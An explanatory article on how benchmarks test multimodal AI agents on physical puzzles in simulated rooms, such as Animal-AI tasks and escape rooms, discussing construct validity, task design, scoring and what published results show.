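# Testing multimodal AI agents on puzzles in simulated physical rooms: how the benchmarks are designed and what their results show

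## What a simulated-room benchmark is

A simulated-room benchmark tests whether a language model can solve a physical puzzle, such as getting at an object behind an obstacle, by controlling a body in a computer-generated 3D room. The models tested are multimodal, meaning they take images as well as text. Papers also call them multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or vision-language models (VLMs). The agent is the model together with the software that lets it observe and act. It receives a picture of the room, chooses an action, receives a new picture showing the result, and chooses again. This cycle is called the perception-action loop. An episode is one attempt at one task. It starts when the room is reset and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or uses up a fixed budget. A benchmark's main result is usually the share of episodes that end in success.

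Researchers build these tests to learn about physical understanding, which is the ability to predict how objects will behave and choose actions based on those predictions, including when the objects or conditions change. An agent may solve a puzzle without this ability, by trying every command in turn or because the same puzzle was in its model's training data. An agent may also work out the right plan but fail because it turned ten degrees too far. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures, and nearly every choice in building a simulated room affects it.

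### Three turns in a room

In a small invented task, an agent is told to open a locked door. The room also contains a table and a cardboard box on the floor, with a key behind the box.

Before the first turn, the simulator holds a complete description of the room, including where every object stands, what the box weighs, how much friction the floor has, where the key lies and that the lock is shut. The model receives almost none of this. It gets the instruction, a list of permitted commands and an egocentric view, which is an image from a camera on the agent's own body. The image shows the door, the table and the box, but not the key. The model writes a sentence of reasoning (something could be behind the box) and outputs a command to push the box half a metre to the left. The physics engine, a program that computes how simulated objects move, collide and come to rest, then calculates that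 the box slides 30 centimetres and stops against a table leg.

On the second turn, only the box's position has changed in the simulator. The new image shows the box against the table leg, with half of the key visible beside it. No message reports that the push fell short, so the model has to detect this from the image if it matters. The model outputs a command to pick up the key. The simulator checks that the key is within reach and unobstructed, then attaches it to the agent's hand. This step involves very little physics, since the simulator doesn't model fingers gripping the key and the key cannot slip.

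By the third turn, the simulator's record lists the key as in the hand and the lock as still shut. The image shows a hand, a key and a door, but not whether the door is locked. The model outputs a command to open the door with the key. The lock opens and the door swings past 60 degrees. The task's success condition is "the door stands open by at least 60 degrees", which is a predicate, a condition on the simulated world that a program can check. The predicate now holds, so the episode ends.

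Much of the work took place outside the model. The harness, the software around the model, built its prompts, ran its commands, kept its notes and returned feedback. The action interface, the set of commands the agent may give, consisted of named skills such as "pick up the key". If the commands had been joint movements instead, the second turn alone might have taken dozens of them. In other designs, the language model works with a robot policy, a second model trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one kind of robot policy. A score therefore measures the whole system, and crediting it to the language model requires further argument.

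### The loop in symbols

Let $s_t$ be the hidden state of the room after $t$ actions, $o_t$ the observation the agent receives, $a_t$ the action it chooses and $g$ the instruction. One turn of the loop is then

$$o_t = O(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(g, o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).$$

$O$ stands for the camera, $\pi$ for the agent and $T$ for the simulator. A predicate $P$ maps a state to true or false. The episode ends in success as soon as $P(s_t)$ is true, and in failure if $t$ reaches the budget first. A number called the seed fixes any random choices the simulator makes, such as where the key starts, so a later run can repeat the same room or deliberately vary it.

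*EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) runs almost exactly this loop on 328 tasks, with a limit of 24 steps. Its predicates are based on the state $s$, not the model's own account of events, so an agent cannot pass by saying that the door is open. An episode can also end with an answer. *ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a question about the room and up to 30 steps to gather evidence before it answers.

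The standard name for such a setup is a partially observable Markov decision process, a term *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) uses for its suite of physics puzzles. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation $o$ but never the state $s$. *DeepPHY* also adds an outer loop, in which the agent may attempt the same puzzle several times with a record of its failed attempts.

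Part of the gap between $s$ and $o$ comes from the camera, which cannot see through a box or behind the agent's back. Images also don't show some quantities, such as mass, which the agent can learn only by pushing or lifting something. The rest of the gap depends on what the builder chooses to give the model. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes a household simulator that returns a screen capture and a record of every interactive object's current state after each action. Passing that record to the model would turn the key-and-door task into a planning exercise, because the prompt would contain the key's coordinates from the start. Without the record, the agent has to search for the key and remember where it was, because a key it saw two turns ago may no longer be in the frame.

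### Earlier tests and what they left out

Written questions are the simplest way to test knowledge of everyday physics. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) pairs a goal with two solutions, one of them wrong, which often differ by only a word or two. For making an outdoor pillow, the right solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the wrong one replaces the bag with a tin can. The training set alone has more than 16,000 such pairs. People answered about 95% correctly and the best model of the day 77%, but Bisk and colleagues thought it quite possible that models trained on large web crawls would eventually overtake people. The weakness of the format is that if a model can score well just by reading enough text, a high score is weak evidence of what it would do with an actual bag. *GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an item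 from an older question set, in which the model must choose what follows from "I poured water into the glass". It can pick "The glass became full" because it has learned which sentences tend to go together.

Some tests use video. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) takes its method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. In one scenario, a screen rises in front of one or two objects, then comes down to reveal one or two. Combining the two beginnings with the two endings gives four films, two possible and two impossible. The possible and impossible pairs contain exactly the same frames and differ only in the order of events, so a system cannot find the answer in any single image. Jassim and colleagues adapted this method into yes/no questions for multimodal models, with 16 experiments on eight concepts such as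 solidity, inertia and support. In 2023, every model they tested scored at or below the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 80%. Newer open models do little better. *PhysMRV* (2026) reports 48% to 50% for four of them under plain prompting, and at most 58% with a purpose-built system that adds memory retrieval and checking.

High scores on such tests have also proved fragile. V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, scores 98% on the original IntPhys but 54% on *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a successor with photorealistic scenes and moving cameras. People score 96% on the new set. Some of the model's drop may reflect memory rather than physics, because the new films hide objects for longer, but it still suggests that the model lacks a general grasp of object permanence. The original test also has a deeper limit, which Riochet and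 colleagues acknowledged at the outset. It does not measure how well a system can use what it understands, since a system can spot impossible films without ever deciding which box to push. Researchers still build tests of this general type. *DominoBench* (2026), for example, evaluates multi-step physical reasoning from still images.

In household simulators, the agent does act. AI2-THOR offered 120 kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms in which an agent could use discrete commands to open a microwave or slice a loaf. A command failed if its preconditions were not met. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) used AI2-THOR to build a benchmark of seven task types, such as heating a potato and putting it on the counter. The agent had 13 actions and its own camera view, while the planner that generated the 8,055 demonstrations had access to the full state. Some mistakes could not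 be undone, so an agent that sliced the only apple in the kitchen could no longer deliver a whole one. The first baseline models succeeded less than 5% of the time. ALFRED is still in use. *AgentSpec* (2026) runs language-model agents on seven of its tasks, giving them up to 200 steps and a list of the objects visible within 1.5 metres.

These tasks left out most of the physics. A loaf changes from whole to sliced by a fixed rule, whatever the angle of the knife. Xu and colleagues complain that household environments of this kind usually oversimplify physical dynamics. That is fair to say of the tasks but less so of the simulator, AI2-THOR, which had a physics engine with mass, friction and forces from the start. The outcome of ALFRED's tasks seldom depended on that engine. They mostly test whether an agent can find things and do a long series of steps in the right order.

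### The case for interaction, and its price

*A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) puts language models in control of an agent in Animal-AI, a simulated arena for experiments from animal psychology. It also makes the fullest case against question sets. It argues that the questions are cleaner than any situation a deployed agent will meet, and that nobody has validated them on humans or animals as measures of physical common sense. It adds that the questions are fixed, so they can leak into training data, and that they lump together abilities as different as tracking a hidden object and judging a slope. Simulated rooms can also leak into training data unless the builder keeps changing them.

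Another argument for interactive tests is that single-answer tests miss some abilities and failures. *From Perception to Action* (2026) argues that one-turn visual questions fail to test how geometry, contact and support together limit the available actions. *Words to World* (2026), which connects models to real robot arms and cameras instead of a simulation, lists imagining changes of state that did not happen and recovering poorly from surprises among the common failures. Poor recovery cannot appear in a test where the model answers once and stops.

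The best evidence that interaction adds something comes from Hong and colleagues, who varied the interaction and kept the questions the same. Models received one fixed view of the room, 30 views along a random path, the views along an ideal path, or control of the body. Models in control did substantially better than models with fixed or random views, and models often did worse with the random views than with the single view, despite having far more images. Models mostly succeeded when given the ideal views, so on most of these tasks their weak point was choosing what to do, which a test with fixed images does not measure. On some tasks, however, even the ideal views did not help.

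The drawback is that an episode tests many abilities at once. An agent that gets each step right nine times in ten and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a ten-step task about 35% of the time, but that success rate does not show which steps went wrong or why. In EmbodiedEval, GPT-4o, the best model of early 2025, completed 25% of tasks, while people new to the tasks completed 97%. Cheng and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds: imagining or overlooking objects, exploring too little, confusing directions and planning badly. Only the planning failures relate to physical understanding, in cases where agents misread the effects of their own actions.

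Difficulty steering the body can outweigh everything else a task tests. Mecattaf and colleagues gave models one image after each script of movements, so a model that turned 180 degrees could pass a goal at 90 degrees without seeing it. Other models lined up almost correctly with the goal and walked past it. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks the difficulty of control may outweigh that of the cognitive problem they meant to pose. Hong and colleagues also observed that errors compound, with a poor action yielding an uninformative view that leads to a worse action, until the budget runs out. Researchers usually separate such causes with an ablation, which repeats the test with one component removed to see how much it mattered. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they supplied the ideal views, which removed the choice of where to look.

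### What a builder has to decide

To turn the key-and-door task into a benchmark, a designer must first decide which physical ability to test. As it stands, success depends more on guessing hiding places than on predicting how boxes slide. To test searching and unlocking, as the simulated escape rooms of EscapeCraft do, the designer has to write clues and locks that an agent cannot get past by trying everything. To test an agent's grasp of shape, contact and gravity, the designer needs a different puzzle, perhaps one with a box too heavy to push and a plank that could serve as a lever.

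The builder also sets the room's physics, including details such as the mass of the box and the friction of the floor. The builder then chooses what the agent receives (images alone, or a list of objects too) and what it can do, from joint movements to a single "pick up" command. The limit on the agent's actions has to be high enough to allow reasonable mistakes but too low for blind trial and error to succeed. The builder must also decide whether the agent gets practice attempts.

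The builder next decides how to score each attempt, including one where the agent finds the key but never opens the door. After the agent has been tested, the builder has to find out what caused each pass and fail, and test whether the ability carries over to a heavier box, an unfamiliar room or a real room. How much physical understanding we can infer from a success depends on all of these choices.

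## Deciding which physical ability to test

Benchmark designers first choose an ability to test, such as keeping track of hidden objects, judging whether a stack will hold, or using one object to move another. They then need a task that agents with the ability usually pass and agents without it usually fail. This is difficult in simulated rooms because every task also requires seeing, steering and following instructions.

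### From a named ability to a task

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examine construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to. They describe a benchmark as a series of linked steps in which a task represents a phenomenon, a metric scores the task, and the benchmark's makers use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. If the task represents the phenomenon poorly, careful scoring won't make the claim valid.

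Two tasks in Animal-AI, a simulated arena for experiments from animal psychology, show how a test can miss the ability it is meant to measure. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) gave children aged 6 to 10 two tasks modelled on string-pulling, a standard test of simple tool use. In a laboratory, infants can pull a reward towards themselves at about 42 weeks old. In the simulated version, the player has to use a hook to drag a green ball out of a deadly red zone, and most of the children did badly. The player's character has no hands and no "pull" command, so a child must either turn away from the ball and push the hook's handle or reverse into the handle. The hook is also too large to see all at once. Eight-year-olds who fail this task almost certainly understand hooks, so their failure reveals very little about tool use.

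The opposite error is a task that an agent can pass without the ability it is meant to test. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic rodent experiments into text maps for language models. In one of them, the Morris water maze, a rodent must use landmarks to learn where an escape platform is hidden in a pool. The text map shows the platform as a symbol, so a simple path-search program that learns nothing can find a route to it and pass every time.

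Benchmark builders can check for both errors before testing any models by confirming that people who clearly have the ability pass and that a crude program clearly lacking it fails.

Many benchmarks lack such checks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61% of cases, the ability being measured combined several smaller ones, as physical understanding does. They recommend measuring the parts separately and testing incidental skills on their own. For example, if a benchmark requires a strict answer format, its makers should test how well each model handles the format alone. The main incidental skill in a simulated room is steering.

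Scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. The children's results in Animal-AI, described below, raise a problem with discriminant validity.

### Borrowing from animal and child psychology

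Animal psychologists have long worked on this problem, since a rat or a crow can often get food through a learned association without understanding the apparatus, and they have designed many experiments to tell the two apart. In tests of object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight, the experimenter hides a reward while the subject watches. Researchers have given versions to infants, several primates and four species of parrot. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated version in which the agent cannot move while a green ball drops behind a wall, and then has to find it. ESI-Bench also draws on psychology, specifically the theory that infants have core knowledge of objects and space.

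The Animal-AI arena is a fenced square, 40 units on a side, and the agent is a sphere one unit across. Green and yellow balls earn points, and a green ball also ends the episode. Red balls and red zones end the episode in failure. The agent loses points at every time step, which pushes it to hurry as hunger would a laboratory animal. Designers can add ramps, tunnels, opaque or transparent walls and blocks of different masses, and the physics engine simulates gravity, friction and collisions. To pass a task, the agent must score a set number of points.

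The Animal-AI Testbed is a fixed set of 300 tasks in this arena, each with three variants, sorted into ten levels.

| Level | Name | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food retrieval | Reach rewards in an open arena |
| 2 | Preferences | Choose the better of several visible rewards |
| 3 | Static obstacles | Get around or over walls, ramps and tunnels |
| 4 | Avoidance | Reach rewards without touching harmful zones |
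| 5 | Spatial reasoning and support | Infer where an unseen reward must be, or knock one off a post |
| 6 | Generalisation | Solve earlier kinds of task with altered colours or obstacle shapes |
| 7 | Internal modelling | Solve earlier kinds of task while the view goes black at intervals |
| 8 | Object permanence and working memory | Find rewards that have passed behind something |
| 9 | Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choose the larger number of rewards, some of them out of sight |
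| 10 | Causal reasoning | Use blocks or other objects as tools to get a reward |

During the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition with more than 60 entrants, developers knew the arena and the objects in it but not the tests. Most entered deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards.

Only part of the Testbed tests physical understanding. Levels 2 and 9 mostly test preferences and counting, and even the names of the more physical levels can mislead. For the children's study, Voudouris and colleagues drew four tasks at random from each level. Of the four from "Spatial reasoning and support", two were mazes with several arms, and one required finding a reward behind the only object that could hide it. In the fourth, the only one that involved support, the player had to push a box into a post to knock a ball down. An agent could therefore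 pass three of these four tasks without understanding how objects are supported.

Using several tasks for each ability helps catch lucky passes. Two of the 40 tasks tested whether an agent would wait for a larger reward. The competition's two best entrants, ironbar and Trrrrr, each passed one and failed the other. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that neither had a general ability to wait, and that details of each layout decided the outcome. Trrrrr could also get around a Y-shaped fence when the ball was inside the Y, but not when the agent and ball traded places. Testers who used only the easier version would have concluded that Trrrrr understood detours.

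The 52 children in the analysis earned 61% of the available points on average, against 34% for 30 competition agents. Children and agents did about equally well on Levels 1 and 2, and the children did better on all the others. Some children solved even the hardest tasks, so none were impossible in the simulation. Age made little difference to the scores. The children fell into two loose groups, and those who often played joystick-controlled games tended to be in the same one. The clustering was weak and the children played at home unsupervised, but the pattern suggests that the scores partly measured practice with video games, which shouldn't affect a test of whether someone can track a hidden ball.

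### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf and colleagues gave the same 40 tasks to three multimodal models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model attempted each task three times, for 12 trials per level. They compared the models' scores with those of the competition's top ten agents and of all 59 children who had finished the 40 tasks, including seven whom the earlier analysis dropped for doing poorly on Level 1.

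The models controlled the agent with short scripts that could use three commands. "Go" moves the agent forwards or backwards by a number of units, and momentum carries it slightly further on long moves. "Turn" rotates it by a number of degrees, rounded down to a multiple of six. "Think" lets the model describe the scene and plan without affecting the arena. After each script, the model received a new image, the agent's remaining health, which tracks its points, and the record of the episode so far.

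The models passed some tasks on Levels 1 and 2 and occasional ones on Levels 5, 6 and 8. They scored close to zero on the later levels. They never beat the top ten competition agents, but they matched them on a few levels where almost nobody succeeded. The children did better throughout, and their range of scores overlapped with the models' only on Levels 4, 5, 9 and 10.

A second experiment tested whether the models had simply failed to understand how the game worked. The children had watched a two-minute introductory video, so Mecattaf and colleagues gave the models a rough equivalent by adding a worked example of a tutorial level to the prompt, with images of the objects and the script used at each step. They ran this version only on Levels 1 to 3, where scores had room to fall as well as rise. Overall, it made no notable difference. GPT-4o improved on Levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse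 on both, and Claude got slightly worse on Level 1 and better on Level 2. With 12 trials per level, one changed result moves a score by eight percentage points, so most of these shifts could easily be noise.

### Reasoning or steering?

Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that language models may lack physical common sense that children have, but they doubt whether the comparison was fair. Children and competition agents could adjust course at every time step, while the models had to wait for the image that followed each script. The models could also send at most 30 scripts per episode, a limit that didn't apply to the children or the competition agents. Children could learn from one task to the next, whereas the models started each task with no memory of the last.

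Simple geometry shows how much steering could matter. If a ball is the same size as the agent and 20 units away, the agent's heading has to be within about three degrees to touch it. Turns come in steps of six degrees, so even the best available heading can be three degrees off. The prompt also told the models not to use turns of less than 25 degrees, so a correction of 12 degrees took two turns in opposite directions. For distant balls, the prompt recommended lining up, going halfway, lining up again and then finishing the approach, which takes at least four scripts per ball. One Level 1 task has ten yellow balls scattered among ten red ones. Collecting all the yellow balls this way would take at least 40 scripts, and the limit was 30.

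The images caused problems of their own. In several Level 8 tasks the player has to watch a ball roll behind an obstacle. A child sees this as continuous motion, while a model saw three opening images and then one more after each script, and may have missed the moment when the ball disappeared. In that case, its failure says nothing about object permanence. The prompt may also have made other tasks easier than intended. It told models that they could see through transparent walls but not walk through them, which is much of what a transparent-barrier task tests. (The best competition agents, without such a hint, kept driving into the barrier.)

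Level 1 offers a partial control, since a model in an open arena has little to do except see, choose and steer. The models' scores fell from Level 1 to Level 3. This could be because they reasoned poorly about the obstacles, or because obstacles require more turns and each turn is another chance to go off course. The near-zero scores on later levels are therefore weak evidence for or against physical reasoning. A version of each task with the same path but no physical problem would have been much more informative. Mecattaf and colleagues propose letting models control the agent frame by frame, or training them on simple navigation before the test.

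These scores are outdated, since the three models are more than two years old and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones on the Testbed. The closest substitute is Bugaud's set of text mazes, where Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 38% for random moves and approximately 78.9% for rodents, a figure Bugaud derived from published experiments. In a maze that requires remembering which of eight arms have already been visited, Claude Opus 4.7 solved every trial, while the best open-weight model solved 10%.

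This is good evidence that newer models keep track of where they have been much better than small open models do. It is not evidence about physics, because nothing slides or falls in these grid worlds. The headline figure is also somewhat high because it uses each model's best result from three ways of drawing each maze. The number of actions a model could send per call still mattered a lot. On the same mazes, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 29% with one action, 52% with up to four and 20% with up to sixteen.

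### Starting from a household goal

Builders can also start from something people want done, such as tidying a room or fetching a cup, and work out what it demands of an agent. *TongSIM* (2025), a simulation platform, mixes the two approaches by including household tasks that draw on early childhood development. Such tasks are closer to what a robot might one day do, but a score on a whole task is hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025), 17 models did poorly, and the paper suggests that they may rely on surface correlations instead of understanding objects and space. That may well be right, but the tasks were not matched for difficulty, and poor steering or vision could have produced the same result.

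Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *WorldLeague*, illustrate the problem with a robot fetching a cup. The robot only has to look if it is asked for a cup it can already see, but it has to remember the earlier scene if it is asked for whichever cup has moved since it was last in the room. Both tasks count as cup delivery, but success at the easier one isn't evidence of memory. WorldLeague therefore sorts its 60 tasks into six dimensions by their main challenge. Only seven tasks mainly test the consequences of physical actions, such as choosing a stacking order that leaves a tower stable. Another 17 mainly test geometry, such as turning a cutting board so that it fits into a narrow slot. An overall score on WorldLeague thus mostly reflects other abilities, including searching and remembering.

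Grouping tasks by the main ability they require doesn't isolate that ability. *Mind2Act World* (2026) has separate groups of tasks for reasoning, precise execution and the two combined, but the reasoning tasks still involve grasping and placing objects. The combined tasks are also longer, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that combining the two skills caused the difficulty. The benchmark helps somewhat by recording whether an agent picked the wrong object or failed to place the right one. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) instead divides each of its 307 tasks into two to eleven checkable subtasks and labels them by the capability they test. This shows where an agent stopped, but a label such as "spatial reasoning" is still the builder's opinion of what the subtask required.

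Measuring a task's demands directly leaves less to opinion. In all 1,218 episodes of *HumanCLAW* (2026), the agent is told to find an object of a given type, walk up to it and sit on it. Each episode gets separate grades for route length, the number of turns and rooms along the route, and the number of obstacles near it. Researchers can then check whether success falls with distance or with clutter, although the grades may be partly correlated because longer routes tend to have more turns. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) separately tests pointing at a named object, approaching one, searching for one and recognising its state, then combines such skills in longer tasks. An agent that can't approach a visible object will probably fail the longer tasks too, even if it understands them.

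Benchmarks tend not to test prediction specifically. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, separates capabilities that a task merely involves from those for which a benchmark provides specific evidence. It compares ten benchmarks that link vision and language to physical action. All ten provide such evidence for acting, and most provide it for perceiving and planning. None provides it for anticipating the consequences of an action, which is central to physical understanding.

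The borrowed experiments seem the better starting point for testing a specific ability. They come with controls, known ways of cheating, and results from children and animals, though builders still have to show that each one works in simulation. The household approach is better for finding which part of a useful job an agent fails at. A builder who wants evidence of physical understanding can combine the two approaches by keeping the goal fixed and changing one demand at a time.

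In the key-and-door room, for instance, suppose an agent opens the door in 90% of episodes when the key lies in the open, 85% when it sees the key slide behind a light box, and 30% when it has to lever a heavy box aside with a plank. (These numbers are invented.) Hiding the key barely lowers the success rate. The much larger drop with the heavy box could mean that the agent doesn't understand levers, or that it struggles with the extra commands or with handling the plank. To find out, the builder can add a fourth version, in which the agent has to pick up the same plank, carry it to a marked spot and press down on it to open the door. This requires similar movements but no understanding of levers. If the agent succeeds in 80% of those episodes, most of the drop probably comes from not understanding levers rather than from clumsiness.

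## Writing puzzles of searching and unlocking

The key-and-door room is a small escape room, a puzzle in which the player must find hidden things and use them in the right order to get out. Escape rooms are relatively easy to write and grade because the builder can list every necessary step in advance. *EscapeCraft* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates such rooms and MM-Escape, a benchmark made with it.

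### The prop chain

Each EscapeCraft room starts as a prop chain, an ordered list of items and interactions that ends at the exit. A prop is something the player needs, such as a key or a note with a password. For each entry, the builder records what opens it, what it contains and whether it is visible at the start. Here is a three-step chain for the key-and-door room, in roughly the format Wang and colleagues use:

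| Entry | Opens with | Contains | Visible at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on the table | – | The code 4071 | Yes |
| Metal box | The code 4071 | The key | Yes |
| Key | – | – | No |
| Door (the exit) | The key | – | Yes |

The agent has to take the note, enter its code at the box and use the key on the door. When a box opens, the agent automatically receives its contents, so taking the key isn't a separate step.

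The length of the chain sets the difficulty. At Difficulty-1 the agent only has to find and open the door. Difficulty-2 adds a key or a password, and Difficulty-3 requires both. The password comes first in about half of the Difficulty-3 rooms, as in the example, and the key comes first in the rest. Builders can make chains much longer. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which replaces the 3D room with text and software tools, has 270 puzzles at difficulty levels from 5 to 25.

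A generator then turns the chain into a furnished room. It extends ProcTHOR, an earlier program that lays out simulated houses automatically. It reads a file listing each item's style, position and size, and whether the agent can interact with it. It then adds furniture to suit a living room, kitchen, bathroom or bedroom. Single rooms hold 15 to 20 objects on average. MM-Escape has 63 of these scenes, including 11 single rooms at each of the first two levels and 21 at the third. The remaining scenes join two rooms, so the agent has to tell the final exit from the door it entered through.

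At each step the agent can move, turn, tilt its view and "grab" the object under a red dot in the centre of the image, if it is close enough. The same grab command picks up a note and opens a box or the door. An inventory lists what the agent is carrying. To unlock the door in the example, the agent centres the dot on the door, grabs, and specifies the key from its inventory. If it tries the door without the key, the harness reports what kind of item it needs.

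### Grading an episode

Escape rate is the share of episodes in which the agent gets out, which a program can check with a single predicate. Because the chain lists the steps along the way, Wang and colleagues can also measure partial progress:

$$\text{prop gain} = \frac{\text{props obtained}}{\text{props in the chain}}, \qquad \text{grab success rate} = \frac{\text{successful grabs}}{\text{all grabs}}, \qquad \text{grab ratio} = \frac{\text{all grabs}}{\text{all steps}}.$$

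Suppose an agent has 100 steps in the example room. It takes the note, opens the box and gets the key. It also makes 18 failed grabs at a lamp, some cushions and the wall beside the door, and runs out of steps before escaping. It has both props, so its prop gain is 2/2, or 100%. Two of its 20 grabs succeeded, so its grab success rate is 10%, and its grab ratio is 20/100, or 0.20. The run counts as zero toward the escape rate.

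The printed formula for prop gain differs slightly from the one above, with successful grabs in the numerator. Wang and colleagues can't have used quite that formula. The scene-by-scene results for people in the conference version of the paper, *How Do Multimodal Large Language Models Handle Complex Multimodal Reasoning?*, show that opening the door counts as a successful grab. By the printed formula, an agent that escaped from the example room would have a prop gain of 150%, from three successful grabs and two props.

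### The 2025 results

The table gives escape rates at each level, followed by two figures for Difficulty-3 only. The limits were 50, 75 and 100 steps.

| | Difficulty-1 | Difficulty-2 | Difficulty-3 | Average steps | Grab success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21 | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73% | 71% | 50 | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% | 55% | 47% | 73 | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 45% | 40% | 82 | 16% |
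| Llama 3.2 11B | 64% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 4% |
| Phi-3 Vision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0% |

Wang and colleagues say that performance drops dramatically as the rooms get harder, but for the three strongest models, most of the drop came with the first prop, and the second made little further difference. The first two levels have 11 rooms each, so a single room moves a score by nine percentage points, and the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

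Many failures came after the agent had what it needed. Gemini 1.5 Pro collected 91% of the props at Difficulty-2 but escaped from only 55% of the rooms, so in several rooms it had the key or password and still didn't get out. Gemini and Claude often got stuck in corners, GPT-4o tended to retrace its own path, and Phi-3 mostly turned on the spot. All of them commonly failed to put the red dot on the object they wanted. Wang and colleagues also compared the distance each model travelled with the length of the shortest possible route. The correlation was close to zero for GPT-4o and Gemini, which suggests that wandering affected the distance they travelled far more than the layout of the room did.

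Some failures do look like poor inference. In one trial, Wang and colleagues displayed the password as a pattern of numbers on the wall instead of writing it on a note. When the pattern was near the door, GPT-4o read it and left within five steps, while Gemini saw it, didn't recognise it as the password and kept searching the room. When the pattern was further from the door, GPT-4o failed too, moving back and forth between the bed and the wall until it ran out of steps. This is only a case study, but it separates seeing a clue from realising what it is for, which the escape rate does not.

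The order of the props also mattered. Gemini escaped from 64% of Difficulty-3 rooms when the password came first and 30% when the key came first, while people found the two orders about equally easy. The length of a prop chain therefore only partly measures how hard it is for a given model.

### Did the model mean to do that?

A grab takes whatever is under the red dot, so a model aiming for a television can pick up a key instead. To find out how often this happened, Wang and colleagues had each model state its reason for every action, then had GPT-4o judge whether that reason matched what the agent had interacted with. The resulting score, which they call intent-outcome consistency, was 26.5% for GPT-4o, 26.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Difficulty-3 rooms. They conclude that many of the completed steps were accidental.

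If that is right, the escape rates overstate how well these models understood what they were doing, and some of GPT-4o's 71% is luck. The size of the effect is less certain, because a model that writes "I will check the table" and picks up the note lying on it might count as inconsistent, even though it was looking in a sensible place. GPT-4o also judged its own episodes along with those of the other models.

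### Longer puzzles without steering

*VisEscape* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the need to navigate. It has 20 rooms, each with four walls that the agent sees in ready-made images. At every step the agent chooses from a list of available actions, such as turning to the east wall, inspecting a drawer or unlocking it with a key. It is told only to escape the room and has to discover what else it needs to do. An ideal player passes about eight checkpoints in 27 steps. Each room also has one or two code locks, which the agent opens by connecting clues from different places, for instance by matching the colours of objects.

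In VisEscape, people escaped in 82.5% of attempts, while no model reached 10%. GPT-4o escaped in 3%, far below the 71% it scored in the hardest single rooms of MM-Escape. It did worse despite VisEscape's easier controls because the puzzle chains are longer and the links between clues are harder to see.

Lim and colleagues then added two components to the harness. One kept organised notes on the room, what the agent had inspected and what it had tried. The other made the model reason before each action and assess the result. With both, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0% to 25% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 7% to 22%. The share of Claude's object interactions and code entries that repeated earlier ones fell from 29% to 6%. A good part of the original failure was therefore due to poor record-keeping, which developers can fix without changing the model.

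The agents had most of their remaining trouble with the code locks. In another experiment, an agent that made no progress for 30 steps received a hint about the next checkpoint, and the hint could include the code itself. With these hints, Claude escaped in 90% of attempts and GPT-4o in 95%, although they needed hints for only about a fifth of the checkpoints they completed. In a long chain, one hard lock can make the whole attempt fail because the agent can't reach anything after it.

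Lim and colleagues also took one code puzzle from each room and showed the models the clue and the lock together, telling them the two were related. GPT-4o solved 13 of the 20 on its first attempt when it reasoned before answering. In the rooms, it opened only 26% of the code locks. It presumably never reached some of them, but the gap suggests that finding a clue and connecting it with the right lock was harder than working out the code.

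### Adding sound and a clock

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old models. *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends EscapeCraft with sound and time, and reports somewhat newer results. Its 66 rooms fall into six sets of 11. Three sets follow the original levels. At Difficulty-1 the agent again only has to find the door and open it, while the next two levels add a recorder that speaks a password or instruction once the agent walks up and switches it on. Two more sets add a second recorder that gives irrelevant numbers. In the last set, switching on the recorder makes a password appear somewhere in the room for 20 seconds and then disappear for good.

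These rooms use simulated time. The agent moves at two metres per second and turns at 60 degrees per second, and each grab takes half a second. Turning 180 degrees, crossing six metres and grabbing something would take 6.5 seconds, so the 20-second limit is enough for an agent that knows where to go. The score is one minus the fraction of the time used, so finding the password after five seconds earns 75%, and never finding it earns zero.

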